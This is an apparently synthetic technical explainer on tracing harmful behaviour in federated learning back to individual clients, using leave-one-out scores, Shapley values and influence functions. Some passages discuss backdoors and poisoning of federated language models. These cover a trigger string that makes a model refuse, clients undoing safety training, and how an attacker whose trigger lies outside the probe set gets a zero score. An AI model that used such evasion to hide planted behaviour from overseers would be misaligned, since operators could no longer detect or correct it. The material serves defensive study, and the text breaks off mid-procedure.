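# Tracing harmful behaviour to individual clients in federated learning with influence functions and Shapley values

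## Federated training and why a server would trace harm to a client

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data from many participants without collecting that data in one place. A central server sends the current model to the participants, called clients. Each client trains the model for a while on its own data and sends back the changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The server then merges those changes into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, named the method and developed it for mobile phones, whose photos and typed text are often too private or too large to upload. Hospitals and banks have since adopted it for records they are not allowed to pool.

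Federated training makes the server's operator responsible for a model whose training data it cannot inspect. If the shared model becomes more likely to give dangerous advice, the operator may want to know which clients' updates caused the change. Two families of methods score each client's contribution. Influence functions estimate how much a client's update altered the model's behaviour, using the gradient of that behaviour with respect to the model's parameters. Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, compare models built with and without the client's update, across many combinations of the other clients.

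### One round of federated averaging

Training runs in rounds. Write w_t for the full list of parameters at the start of round t. In the standard procedure, as Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, set it out, the server first selects some of the clients that are available; a phone might qualify only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. The server sends w_t to the selected clients. Each client i runs ordinary gradient descent on its own data and arrives at its own version of the model, w_i. What it contributes is the difference, its update Δ_i = w_i − w_t. The server collects the updates and computes

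w_(t+1) = w_t + Σ p_i Δ_i

where the sum runs over the round's clients and p_i is the aggregation weight, usually the client's share of the training examples. Three clients with 100, 300 and 600 examples get weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. McMahan and colleagues wrote the rule as a weighted average of the clients' models, which comes to the same thing because the weights sum to 1.

If a client took a single step of gradient descent over all its data, Δ_i would be the gradient of its training loss at w_t, multiplied by the negative of the step size. Clients normally take many steps, because sending updates is slow compared with computing locally. Δ_i is then the sum of those steps, most of which the client computed at points some distance from w_t.

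Adding up client updates works only because all the clients start training from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images and averaged their parameters. The average was a bad model when the two networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. An update is therefore meaningful only relative to the w_t that the client received.

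Clients may be phones or organisations, and their number varies widely. For phones, Avent and colleagues give typical figures of 50 to 5,000 devices per round and 500 to 10,000 rounds. The system uses no client identifiers, and a given phone will probably take part only once, so its score will probably rest on a single update. Organisations typically number between 2 and 100. Each has a name and can take part in every round, so a server can accumulate scores for a hospital, for example, over the whole of training.

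In the plain procedure, the server receives every Δ_i and has every p_i. Under secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, it receives only sums of updates. It never receives the clients' data, although updates can leak some of it. McMahan and colleagues point out that in a simple model based on word counts, the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words a user typed.

The server also cannot see a client's intent. *ProToken* (Gill, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) describes hospitals that jointly train a language model to help with diagnosis. The model refuses to answer a question about migraine treatment when the question contains a certain odd string, because one hospital's training data paired that string with the refusal. This is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. An attacker could have put it there, but a faulty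 data pipeline or leftover placeholder text can also corrupt a hospital's data, and identical training data would produce the same update whatever the cause.

### Honest clients whose data differ

Much of the theory of distributed training assumes that each client's data are a random sample from one common pool, or independent and identically distributed (IID). Client data in federated learning are almost always non-IID.

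Avent and colleagues sort the differences between clients' data into several kinds. The inputs may differ, since people write the same word with different slants and stroke widths. The mix of labels may differ, since kangaroos are found in Australia and in zoos. The same label may cover different inputs. For example, photographs of parked cars show snow in winter only in some regions. The same input may call for different labels, because the next word a person is likely to type depends on taste and region. Clients may also hold very different amounts of data.

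As a result, honest updates also differ, sometimes greatly, which matters for tracing harm. If a poison-control centre and a law firm were both clients of one chat model, the centre's update would differ from the law firm's and might well make the model more likely to discuss lethal doses, though nobody at the centre meant any harm.

### Language models and small adapters

A large language model has billions of parameters, and sending an update for each one from every client in every round takes a lot of bandwidth. In most federated work on such models, clients therefore train only a small set of added parameters. The most common method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed. For a weight matrix W, the client trains two thin matrices, B and A, and the model uses W + BA in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the rank (the inner dimension of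 BA) is 16, the client trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

NVIDIA (2026) reports that FedUMM, which trains such adapters on a frozen model for images and text, cut communication from 28.6 GB to 0.094 GB per client per round. It kept about 97% of the performance of centralised training on two benchmarks.

With LoRA, w_t contains only the entries of A and B, and the formula for the round still holds. However, the server usually averages the clients' A matrices and B matrices separately, and the product of two averages is not the average of the products. The merged model's behaviour is therefore not quite a blend of what the clients trained, and the rest of the network complicates the relationship further.

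Very few organisations appear to fine-tune large language models with federated learning outside research. Google has the best-documented production system. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that every production language model trained on user data in Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, uses federated learning. These are small models for tasks such as predicting the next word. Training large models on phones strains current systems, so Google tunes the large model behind the keyboard's proofreading feature on synthetic text and uses small federated models to weight the synthetic examples.

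Google has since replaced the system in which phones computed gradients and uploaded them under secure aggregation. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacement, in which phones upload encrypted training examples. Only a program that Google has published in advance can decrypt them, inside secure hardware that keeps the contents hidden from the operator. Phones no longer compute updates, so any scoring of clients would have to be part of the published program. The largest model Google has trained this way has 10 million parameters, hundreds of times fewer than a modest chat model.

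There is even less evidence of federated training between organisations. For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 practitioners from May to September 2025. They concluded that adoption remains limited, often for organisational reasons: few potential clients know of the method, contracts and privacy law are hard to settle, and the parties need persuading to trust one another. The systems of this kind that Daly and colleagues mention handle hospital records and fraud detection for banks. NVIDIA lists the Cancer AI Alliance, a consortium of cancer centres, among the users of its federated software, but says only that the alliance trains "AI models", which could be for image analysis as easily as for text.

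Training described as "federated" can also take place on one machine. AI4EOSC, a European research-computing project, led a public leaderboard with a federated medical language model that started from an existing model of eight billion parameters. The project trained it on a public dataset using a single graphics processor, with software emulating the clients. In most experiments on tracing harm in large language models, the researchers likewise invent the clients, and they plant the harm themselves. They can check a score against the client they know caused the harm, but the experiments don't show how closely the invented clients resemble real ones.

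### Comparing updates with one another

The usual defences against bad clients look for updates that stand out from the rest. One common measure of likeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two updates. It is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two updates, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the updates point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed.

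In a model with only two parameters, three clients of equal weight might send the updates (4, 3), (3, 4) and (−4, 3), each of length 5. The first two have a cosine similarity of (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, so they point in nearly the same direction. The third is perpendicular to the second and has a similarity of −0.28 with the first. Cosine similarity does not depend on length, so (8, 6) has a similarity of exactly 1 with (4, 3), although it moves the model twice as far.

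Krum, one of the best-known defences, adds up the squared straight-line distances from each update to its nearest neighbours and keeps the update with the smallest total. The trimmed mean handles each parameter separately, discarding the few highest and few lowest values that clients sent and averaging the rest. FoolsGold, by contrast, reduces the weight of clients whose updates over time are too alike, as measured by cosine similarity, on the assumption that an attacker who runs many fake clients will send near-copies.

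These rules have known weak points. To use Krum, an operator must specify how many malicious clients to expect, which they rarely know. Jia, Fang and colleagues found that defences applied during training achieve little when client data are strongly non-IID or when many clients are malicious, because honest and malicious updates become hard to tell apart (*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, 2024). Ye, Chai and colleagues showed that a few clients can undo a language model's safety training even with such defences in place (*Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, 2024).

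The toy model shows that comparing updates can remove the wrong client even when the comparison works as designed. Suppose the first parameter minus the second measures the harmful behaviour. The update (4, 3) then raises the harm by 1, while (3, 4) lowers it by 1 and (−4, 3) lowers it by 7. A rule that drops the outlier removes (−4, 3). Averaging the remaining two updates leaves the harm unchanged, whereas averaging all three would have lowered it by 2.33. The rule removes the most beneficial client and keeps the harmful one because it selects updates by their distance from the other updates rather than by their effect on the behaviour.

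### Scoring an update by its effect

Attribution tries to measure the second quantity directly. Because the server holds the model, it can test how an update changes the model's behaviour on prompts of its own choosing, without the client's data. In the toy example, the clients would get scores of 1, −1 and −7 before weighting, where a positive score means that the client made the model more harmful. The score depends on how the operator chose to measure harm and does not indicate motive. The poison-control centre might correctly get a high positive score without intending harm.

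An operator could act on a score immediately by setting a client's weight p_i to zero or a small value before merging the round's updates. The score must then be ready within the round, and a mistake reduces an honest client's effect on the model. If the mistakes recur, the model gradually loses whatever it could learn from that client's data.

A server has more time to investigate after the harm has occurred. Jia and colleagues designed their method, FLForensics, for cases where the defences have failed and a corrupted model is already in use. During some training rounds, the server stores the shared model and the clients' updates. Once someone finds an input that the model gets wrong in the way an attacker intended, the server uses the stored updates to score each client's contribution to that error.

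Keeping clients' updates conflicts with one of the original arguments for federated learning. McMahan and colleagues held that, for the sake of privacy, the server should not keep updates after applying them. Storage used to be an obstacle too, but adapters have mostly removed it. At the sizes that NVIDIA gives for FedUMM, adapter updates from 20 clients over 100 rounds would fill about 190 GB, compared with 57,000 GB for full-model updates. Tracing harm to a client is also more useful when the clients are organisations. The practitioners whom Kuo and colleagues interviewed rely on legal contracts and a central coordinator to establish trust, so an investigator would have a named party to question and perhaps an agreement to invoke, but would have neither with anonymous phones.

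The most drastic remedy is to retrain without the client, which means going back to the last model from before it joined and repeating every round since with the other clients. Subtracting p_i Δ_i from the finished model does not remove all of the client's influence, because every client in every later round started from a model that contained the bad update and built its own update on it. FedRecover aims to reach a clean model without starting from scratch, but it begins only after somebody has identified the malicious clients.

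## Measuring how much a client's update adds to harmful behaviour

Each client's score is based on a measure of harmful behaviour in the whole model. This measure, the harm function H, takes the model's parameters w and returns a larger value the more strongly the model shows the behaviour. The server evaluates H on a probe set, a fixed collection of prompts meant to elicit that behaviour. For a chat model, the probe set might be the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public test collection, and H might be the share that the model answers instead of refusing.

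During a round, the harm measure H changes by H(w_(t+1)) − H(w_t), and a client's score estimates its part in that change. That part can be defined in several ways, which give the same client different scores. The choice of H matters at least as much, because a score can only reflect behaviour that H measures.

### Choosing the harm function

Counting how many harmful requests a model answers requires a rule for what makes an answer harmful. Some researchers search each response for refusal phrases. Others use a trained classifier or have a second language model rate the response, often from 1 to 5. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight such evaluators to the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models to harmful requests with attack text added. With one classifier, the measured rate of harmful answers was 4.4% for the older model and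 1.9% for the newer one. With another, it was 3.5% and 7.7%. A human annotator found little difference between the models (4.2% and 5.0%). The first classifier had missed many pieces of misinformation, and the second had flagged refusals as harmful, mostly refusals of requests about bombs and other weapons.

If those two models had been the shared model before and after a client's update, the client's score would have been negative under one classifier and positive under the other. The harm rate also depends on the threshold. From the same 1-to-5 ratings, Wan and colleagues got a harm rate of 4.6% when they counted ratings of 3 or more, and 1.3% when they counted only the top rating.

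A server could avoid the threshold by averaging the judge's ratings, but the ratings also contain errors. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) reports that judge models overrate the harm of responses that promise help but give none, such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" with nothing after it. A client that only taught the model to open its replies that way could get a positive score. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that a judge's accuracy also varies with the model that wrote the responses. An update that changes the model's style may therefore change the judge's errors as well as the harmfulness of the responses.

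Counts are also coarse. On 520 prompts, one more answered request moves H by 0.19 percentage points, and a client with a small aggregation weight may make harmful answers more likely without changing a single answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. The model's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74.0% got at least one harmful reply when they drew 10,000 random replies to each request. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) argues for measuring the total probability of harmful replies because two models can refuse the same prompt while differing substantially in that probability.

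Gradient-based scores require H to be differentiable, meaning that it has a slope at the current parameters. A count has no useful slope, because a tiny change in w usually changes none of the answers, and when an answer does flip, the count jumps. A judge's rating has a similar problem, because the judge rates specific words and no gradient passes directly through the step that selects them. Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values need only the values of H, so they work with any of these measures.

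The usual differentiable choice is the log-probability of harmful answers written in advance. For n prompts x_k with harmful answers y_k,

H(w) = (1/n) Σ (1/|y_k|) log P_w(y_k | x_k)

where P_w is the probability that the model gives to an answer and |y_k| is the answer's length in tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each of which has a gradient. Dividing by length keeps long answers from dominating. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) notes that the size of a language model's gradients depends heavily on output length. If an update raises the probability of a harmful answer from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the answer's log-probability rises by 2.3, while a count of the model's most likely replies may not move at all.

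This measure is limited because it tracks the probability of particular wordings. A model may become more likely to explain how to pick a lock in different words while the prepared explanation becomes less likely. An honest client whose data contain many numbered instructions may also raise the probability of the prepared answers because they are numbered too.

The problem is worse when H is the log-probability of one observed bad output, although this is the natural choice after an incident. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) used standard influence functions to trace a violent reply about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. The method traced it to training text on topics such as legal terms, tax relief and cooking. They propose replacing the output with a concept, represented by a direction v in the model's internal activations. H then measures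 how strongly the activations point along v, which is differentiable and does not depend on any one wording. They fine-tuned models on four data sets that were half harmful, ranked the examples by each method and retrained without the worst. In all four, retraining reduced an "evil" trait more when the examples were ranked by concept than by standard influence functions. However, they scored training examples on one machine rather than clients, and a direction found in one model may fit less well after many rounds of training.

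No single measure meets every need, so a server could score clients using log-probabilities, then rebuild the model without the highest-scoring ones and have a judge rate the rebuilt model's answers.

### Why accuracy is the wrong measure

Most methods for scoring clients were designed to reward those who improve the model, and they measure accuracy on ordinary test data. This fails for tracing backdoors, because an attacker aims to change the model's output on chosen inputs while preserving its performance on everything else. If the attacker succeeds completely, removing the update does not change accuracy on the test data, and the client's score is zero.

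Cruder backdoors reduce accuracy somewhat. In *A Principled Approach to Data Valuation for Federated Learning*, Wang, Rausch and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers with 100 clients, 30 of them controlled by an attacker, and ranked the clients by their effect on accuracy. Shapley values identified the compromised clients more effectively than leave-one-out scores. With non-IID data, however, some honest clients also contributed little to accuracy, which made the two groups harder to separate. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) reported that honest clients with unusual data often send updates with very low accuracy, while an attacker can keep its update's accuracy normal.

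The same gap appears in language models without any backdoor. In *FedDetox*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a chat model of 1.5 billion parameters with ten simulated clients, on data that were 40% harmful. The share of AdvBench requests that the model answered rose from 10.8% to 30.8%, while its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell only from 59.6% to 57.9%. Training on harmless data alone lowered accuracy by more than that on a test of school mathematics, from 60.7% to 56.8%. Training on the partly harmful data did sharply lower the score on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, from 46.9% to 33.9%, but an operator would have had to guess beforehand which benchmark to watch.

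Pejo (2026), in *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, tested directly how far a client's score depends on the measure. He scored the same clients on accuracy and on three other properties of the shared model:

- Reliability is the share of test inputs whose predicted label stays the same when random noise is added.
- Resilience is the share of correctly classified inputs that keep their label under a deliberate attack on the input.
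- Fairness is 1 minus the gap between two groups in how often the model predicts a given outcome.

The clients trained small classifiers on census records, photographs and film reviews. No client scored highest on every measure, and some improved fairness or resilience while lowering accuracy. Pejo concludes that the scores are largely independent of the accuracy score, which fits his results for 20 clients better than those for four. With 20 clients, all 16 rank correlations between the accuracy score and another score were between −0.1 and 0.1. With four, 11 of the 16 were outside that range, and the strongest was −0.39, meaning that clients who helped accuracy tended to hurt resilience. Rankings of four clients are noisy, so these figures don't establish a consistent relationship. Reliability and resilience scores, however, had a correlation above 0.5. A client's score for one behaviour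 may therefore help predict its score for a closely related one, but its accuracy score is a poor guide to its other scores.

### Three questions about one client

Even after we choose a measure of harm, H, the question "how much harm did this client cause?" can mean three things. Suppose hospitals X, Y and Z train a chat model together, and H is how many of 100 harmful requests the model answers. In round ten, H rises from 10 to 30. The server has kept the round's updates and measures H with different combinations of them. H still reaches 30 if the server leaves out only X's update or only Y's, but it stays at 10 if the server leaves out both. Z's update makes no difference.

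If the server had left client X's update out of this round, the number of harmful answers, H, would still have risen from 10 to 30, because client Y's update was enough on its own. X's leave-one-out score is therefore 0. Y's score is also 0 for the same reason, so leave-one-out attributes none of the 20 added harmful answers to either client.

**What if X had never taken part?** Suppose X's updates in rounds one to nine had weakened the model's refusals without yet changing any answers, and Y's data are ordinary medical records. If the hospitals repeated the training without X, Y would start round ten from a model with its refusals intact and H would end at 10, so X's score is now 20. If they repeated it without Y, X alone would still bring H to 30, so Y's score is 0.

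Combining the round-ten updates shows that clients X and Y together account for 20 points, but no experiment shows how to divide those points between them, so the server needs a rule. The Shapley value averages a client's effect over all the orders in which the clients could join, which gives X and Y 10 points each.

X's score is thus 0, 20 or 10, and each is correct for a different question. The server needs the first to decide whether dropping one update now would help, and the second to decide whether to retrain without a client. The third is useful for ranking suspects when several updates overlap.

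The first question is the cheapest, and the server can answer it exactly from the updates it holds. In symbols, client i's leave-one-out score is

H(w_t + Σ_j p_j Δ_j) − H(w_t + Σ_(j≠i) p_j Δ_j)

This formula leaves the other clients' weights unchanged. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Individual Clients in Federated Learning* (Xue, Niu and colleagues, 2020) instead rescales them to sum to 1, as they would if the client had been absent. The choice can reverse a score's sign. In the earlier toy example, three clients of equal weight changed the harm by 1, −1 and −7, for an average of −2.33. With the weights unchanged, the second client's score is −0.33. With rescaling, the model without it averages 1 and −7, which gives −3, so the client's score is −2.33 − (−3) = +0.67. The score is positive because the client lowered the harm by less than the average of the other two.

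The effect of removing a client permanently is hard to measure exactly because it requires a full rerun of training for each client in question. Xue and colleagues split this effect into the client's absence from the current round and the indirect effect through other clients' later training. Ignoring the indirect effect avoids the reruns, but it gives a score of zero to every client that is not in the current round. If the server picks 5 clients out of 100, the other 95 all score zero.

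Adding up a client's scores over all rounds, as Wang, Rausch and colleagues do to define both leave-one-out scores and Shapley values, does not answer the second question either. Each round's score is calculated with the earlier rounds left as they happened, including whatever the client did in them. In the example, X would get nothing for rounds one to nine and 10 for round ten, which is half of what leaving X out of every round would have prevented.

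An update's measured effect on H may also depend on when H is measured. In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) study how the final model changes if one example is left out of one training step and the rest of training goes ahead as before. An early example's influence shrinks if similar examples follow, since they teach the model much the same thing. In a 410-million-parameter language model, influence on the final model was high for data at the very start of training, low for a long stretch, and higher again towards the end. If client updates behave similarly, a harmful update in an early round may affect the finished model less than its score at the time suggested.

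### Harm from honest clients

None of these questions mentions intent, and a would-be attacker whose update has no effect on H gets a score of zero.

Zhu and colleagues designed their experiment around clients who don't know that their data, such as old chat logs or web text, contain harmful material. The experiment shows that such data would do damage without an attacker, but the researchers made the data themselves, partly by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a safety data set. Few real clients would have data that are 40% harmful.

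Kowal and colleagues give a more natural example, though not a federated one. They fine-tuned a base model on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2–3% are toxic. Fine-tuning raised the model's "evil" rating, given by a judge model on a scale of 0 to 100, from about 0.5 to 2.3. It also raised the model's score on a test of multi-turn conversation from 38 to 67. A client with these data would deserve a small positive harm score but also be among the most useful participants.

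Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) traces this finding to 2023 and extends it to models that take speech as input. The effect is not universal. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three chat models on a cleaned set of ordinary instructions as a control. On AdvBench, the judged harm of the models' responses averaged between 1.00 and 1.13 on a scale where 1 is a clear refusal. So an operator can't assume that a positive score comes from an attack, or that every honest client will have one.

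The most direct federated evidence concerns social bias. In *Investigating Social Bias Propagation in Federated Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (AAAI 2026), Zhao, Fang and colleagues trained four language models with three simulated clients each. Biased clients had stereotyped answers about gender, race or religion, and clean clients had neutral instructions. The researchers measured how often a model preferred a stereotyped sentence to its opposite, and defined bias as the distance of that rate from 50%. When all three clients were clean and the server used plain averaging, LLaMA 3 had a bias of 18.24 points on CrowS-Pairs, one of the two tests. With one biased client, its bias was 21.06 points. The other three models also became more biased on both tests.

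Adding more biased clients did not increase the bias further. LLaMA 3 ended at 19.83 with two biased clients and 20.29 with three, and all four models showed more bias with one biased client than with two or three. Zhao and colleagues suggest that mixed signals interfere with training, but the differences are small for averages of three runs and may be noise. If the pattern is real, it complicates attribution, because a server operator comparing the runs with one and two biased clients would conclude that the second client had reduced the bias.

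Zhao and colleagues also tried scoring in practice. In each round, their server tests every client's model on bias questions and gives clients with high bias exponentially less weight. This lowered LLaMA 3's score from 21.06 to 20.01, undoing a little over a third of the increase. The server doesn't need to know why a client's data are biased. Whatever the cause of a high score, it is reasonable to reduce the client's weight or ask a hospital to check its records, but accusing the client would require evidence about its conduct.

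### Triggers outside the probe set

Gill and colleagues describe a hospital backdoor in which an odd string makes the model refuse a question about migraine. The whole approach can miss a backdoor like this. Suppose one client plants it, no prompt in the probe set contains the string, and the model behaves on every probe exactly as it would if the client had trained on clean data. The client then gets the same score as it would have with clean data, whatever the choice of H.

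If the clean twin would have left H unchanged in every coalition, the attacker's leave-one-out score is exactly zero. The Shapley value is also zero, because one of its defining properties is that a participant who never changes the utility gets nothing. This property protects harmless clients from blame, but in this case it also clears the attacker. A gradient-based score estimates the same change in H, so it is zero too, apart from approximation error. Retraining without the client would not reveal the attack either if the server compares the two models only on the old probes.

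In practice the separation may be less clean. Training on triggered examples could slightly change the probabilities of answers to ordinary prompts, and a log-probability measure might detect that when a count would not. An attacker can counter this by including clean examples in the training, as the attackers in Wang, Rausch and colleagues' experiment did. Guessing an arbitrary trigger is hopeless, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^25 possible five-token strings.

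Ordinary gaps in a probe set cause a milder version of the problem. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their two tests may cover only some kinds of bias, so a client could spread another kind and keep its full weight. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings of a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by orders of magnitude. But they could still predict average and worst-case harm on unseen requests from a good sample of similar ones, which suggests that a larger, more varied probe set would help with these gaps. It would not help with a secret string, because no sample of normal requests contains it.

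Once somebody reports a triggered failure, the server can add that prompt and the bad output to the probe set and go back to its stored updates, as in FLForensics. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* gives some reason to expect this to work. Starting from an observed harmful response, its method picked out the harmful examples in a mixed training set with nearly 100% precision. The investigator could inspect those examples individually, whereas a federated server would have only the clients' updates.

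## Influence scores computed from gradients

An exact leave-one-out score requires measuring H separately for every client in the round. An influence score replaces those measurements with a single gradient. The server computes the harm gradient g, the direction in parameter space in which H rises fastest from the current model, and calculates how far each client's update moves the model in that direction. This method derives from an older statistical tool for single data points. Many of the known failures of influence scores are failures of that tool, and only some also affect the version a server would use.

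### The classical influence function

Influence functions estimate how a trained model would change if one training example had slightly more weight. They come from the robust statistics of the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to modern machine learning in 2017. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) sets out the derivation.

Let R(w) be the average loss over N training examples, and let w* be the parameters that minimise it. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(w) + ε L(z, w), where L(z, w) is the loss on z. At the new minimum the slope is zero:

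∇R(w) + ε ∇L(z, w) = 0

At w* itself, ∇R was zero. If the minimum moves by a small amount δ, ∇R changes by about Cδ, where C is the Hessian of R, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves. Solving Cδ + ε ∇L(z, w*) = 0 gives

δ = −ε C⁻¹ ∇L(z, w*)

This is a Newton step, a jump to where the minimum would be if the loss were exactly quadratic. The inner product of g and δ is then the change in H. Each example normally has a weight of 1/N, so ε = −1/N removes it, and the example's own contribution to H is

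−(1/N) g · C⁻¹ ∇L(z, w*)

The simplest case is fitting one number w to the data 1, 2 and 6 by minimising the average of ½(w − z)². The best w is the mean, 3, and C is 1. For the data point 6, ∇L is 3 − 6 = −3, so the formula gives an estimated increase in w of 1 from including this point. The true increase is 1.5, because the mean without it is 1.5. With 1,000 data points, the estimate would be 0.1% too low. The formula works well when each example is a small part of the data and the loss is bowl-shaped.

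Neural networks rarely meet these conditions. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that the loss is often flat or curves downward in some directions, and that developers seldom train networks all the way to a minimum. C may then have no inverse. The usual fix is to add a constant to its diagonal, but the formula then no longer estimates exactly the effect of removing the example. C is also very large because it has one entry for every pair of parameters. Even for the 131,072 parameters that LoRA trains in the earlier example, C would have about 17 billion entries.

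A federated server also cannot compute C or ∇L(z, w*) itself, because both depend on training examples that stay with the clients. It could ask the clients to do the calculation, but Xue and colleagues note that phones may be offline and have little computing power to spare. The formula also assumes a finished model, but the server must score an update during training to be able to block it.

### The score for one round

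The server does hold one thing that the classical formula has to predict: the change that training on the client's data produced. With Δ_i in hand, it has no use for C⁻¹ and only needs to estimate what a known step does to H. Over a short enough step, H is nearly a straight line, so

H(w_t + Σ p_i Δ_i) ≈ H(w_t) + Σ p_i g · Δ_i

Client i's score is its own term in the sum, p_i g · Δ_i. Suppose a model has two parameters and g = (2, −1), so that H rises with the first parameter and falls with the second. Three clients have weights of 1/3:

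| Client | Update | g · Δ_i | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.167 |
| 2 | (0.1, 0.4) | −0.2 | −0.067 |
| 3 | (−0.2, 0.2) | −0.6 | −0.200 |

The scores add up to −0.1. Harm falls over the round although client 1 raises it, so an operator who watched only H would have no reason to look at client 1.

If H were exactly linear, each score would equal the client's leave-one-out score with the other weights unchanged, and also its Shapley value. Real harm functions are curved, so the scores are only approximations. Suppose H also includes a term equal to 5 times the square of the change in the first parameter. Client 1's true leave-one-out score is then 0.183, and the estimate of 0.167 is 9% too low. If all three updates were ten times as long, the estimate would be 1.67 and the true score 3.33. The error grows with the square of the updates' length, so the estimate is least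 reliable when clients train for many steps between rounds or when an attacker inflates its update.

The server can check the linear approximation by adding up the scores and comparing the total with the measured change in H. A large gap shows that the approximation has failed, but a small gap may only mean that the errors cancel.

LoRA training usually starts with the matrix B set to zero, so that the added product BA has no effect. While B is zero, changing A alone does not change the model, so the part of g for A is also zero. First-round scores therefore do not reflect the clients' changes to A, though this effect fades as B grows.

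Ordinary backpropagation gives g when H is the log-probability of prepared answers. A judge's ratings have no direct gradient, but a technique from reinforcement learning can supply one. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, describe a software library that includes it. The model writes several replies to each probe prompt, and a judge model gives each reply k a rating r_k. The gradient is roughly the average of

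(r_k − r̄) ∇ log P_w(reply k)

where r̄ is the mean rating for that prompt. A step in this direction makes the replies with above-average ratings more likely. Quirke and colleagues report that researchers used the technique to trace emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly bad data makes a model behave badly in general. Filtering out the data they found reduced the misbehaviour about as much as filtering with a dedicated harmful-text classifier, and sometimes more. However, a prompt contributes nothing to g if all its replies get the same rating. For a model that refuses nearly every harmful request, the server would have to draw a great many replies before any of them differed.

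### Following a removal into later rounds

The one-round score leaves out a client's indirect effect through other clients' later training. Xue and colleagues designed Fed-Influence to estimate that effect without rerunning the training. Let e_t be the difference, after round t, between the model that training without client c would have produced and the actual model. It starts at zero and then follows the recursion

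e_t ≈ M_t e_(t−1) + d_t

The term d_t is the immediate effect of leaving client c out of round t, and the server can calculate it exactly from the updates. The term M_t e_(t−1) carries forward the difference from earlier rounds. Without client c, the other clients would have started the round from a slightly different model, and their training would have shrunk or enlarged that difference.

The size of this effect depends on curvature. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η turns a difference δ into (I − ηC)δ, where I is the identity matrix and C is now the Hessian of the client's own loss. M_t is the product of these factors over a client's local steps, averaged over the remaining clients. With one parameter and η = 0.1, a curvature of 2 multiplies the difference by 0.8 at every step. Five steps reduce it to about a third, because both versions of the model move towards the same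 minimum. A curvature of −2 multiplies the difference by 1.2 at every step, so it is 2.5 times as large after five steps and about 9,100 times as large after fifty.

Each round's approximation adds a new error, and M_t shrinks or enlarges the old errors in the same way. Xue and colleagues prove a limit on the total error that takes one of three forms:

- If the loss is strictly bowl-shaped and the learning rate is small, the limit stays fixed however long training lasts.
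- If the loss is convex but flat in places, the limit grows in proportion to the number of rounds.
- If the loss curves downward anywhere, or the learning rate is too large, the limit grows exponentially.

Neural networks generally fall under the exponential case. In a small image network that Xue and colleagues trained, the estimate for one layer rose sharply at about round 125 and reached a length of around 10¹¹ by round 200.

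The remedy is to treat each layer separately and ignore interactions between layers. In every round, the server compares the length of M_t e_(t−1) with that of e_(t−1). Once a layer's difference has grown, the server drops the carried-over term for that layer for the rest of training and keeps only d_t. In the small network, this happened to only one layer. The other layers keep the carried-over term, so a client can have a non-zero score in rounds it did not join.

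The recursion also needs the clients' Hessians. Xue and colleagues approximate them with the gradients of 50 randomly chosen examples per local step, which each client uploads. By their formula, a client that takes two local steps uploads 100 extra vectors, each the size of the model, though they describe the added communication as slight. Gradients of single examples also reveal more about a client's data than an update that combines many of them.

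To test the estimates, Xue and colleagues removed clients one at a time, reran the training and measured the change in loss on test data. The correlation between estimated and actual changes was 0.99 for a simple logistic regression and 0.80 for the small image network with IID data. In the hardest setting, a larger network that learned handwritten characters from 100 clients with non-IID data, it was 0.62, which means the estimates account for about 38% of the variation between clients. That is useful for choosing which clients to examine first, but too weak to establish that a particular client is at fault. When Xue and colleagues dropped the 5% of clients with the worst scores at round 1,500 of 2,000, accuracy rose from 76.1% to 76.5%.

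### From one wrong answer to a list of clients

Jia and colleagues skip the carried-over effects in FLForensics and add up one-round scores instead. Suppose the finished model classifies a photograph of a truck with a small mark in the corner as a bird. H is then the log-probability of "bird" for that photograph, and the server proceeds as follows:

1. During training, it saves the shared model and all the clients' updates every ten rounds.
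2. For each saved round, it computes g from the saved model and takes the inner product with each client's update, after scaling every update to length 1. It multiplies the result by the round's learning rate and adds up each client's results over the saved rounds. The total is the client's target score.
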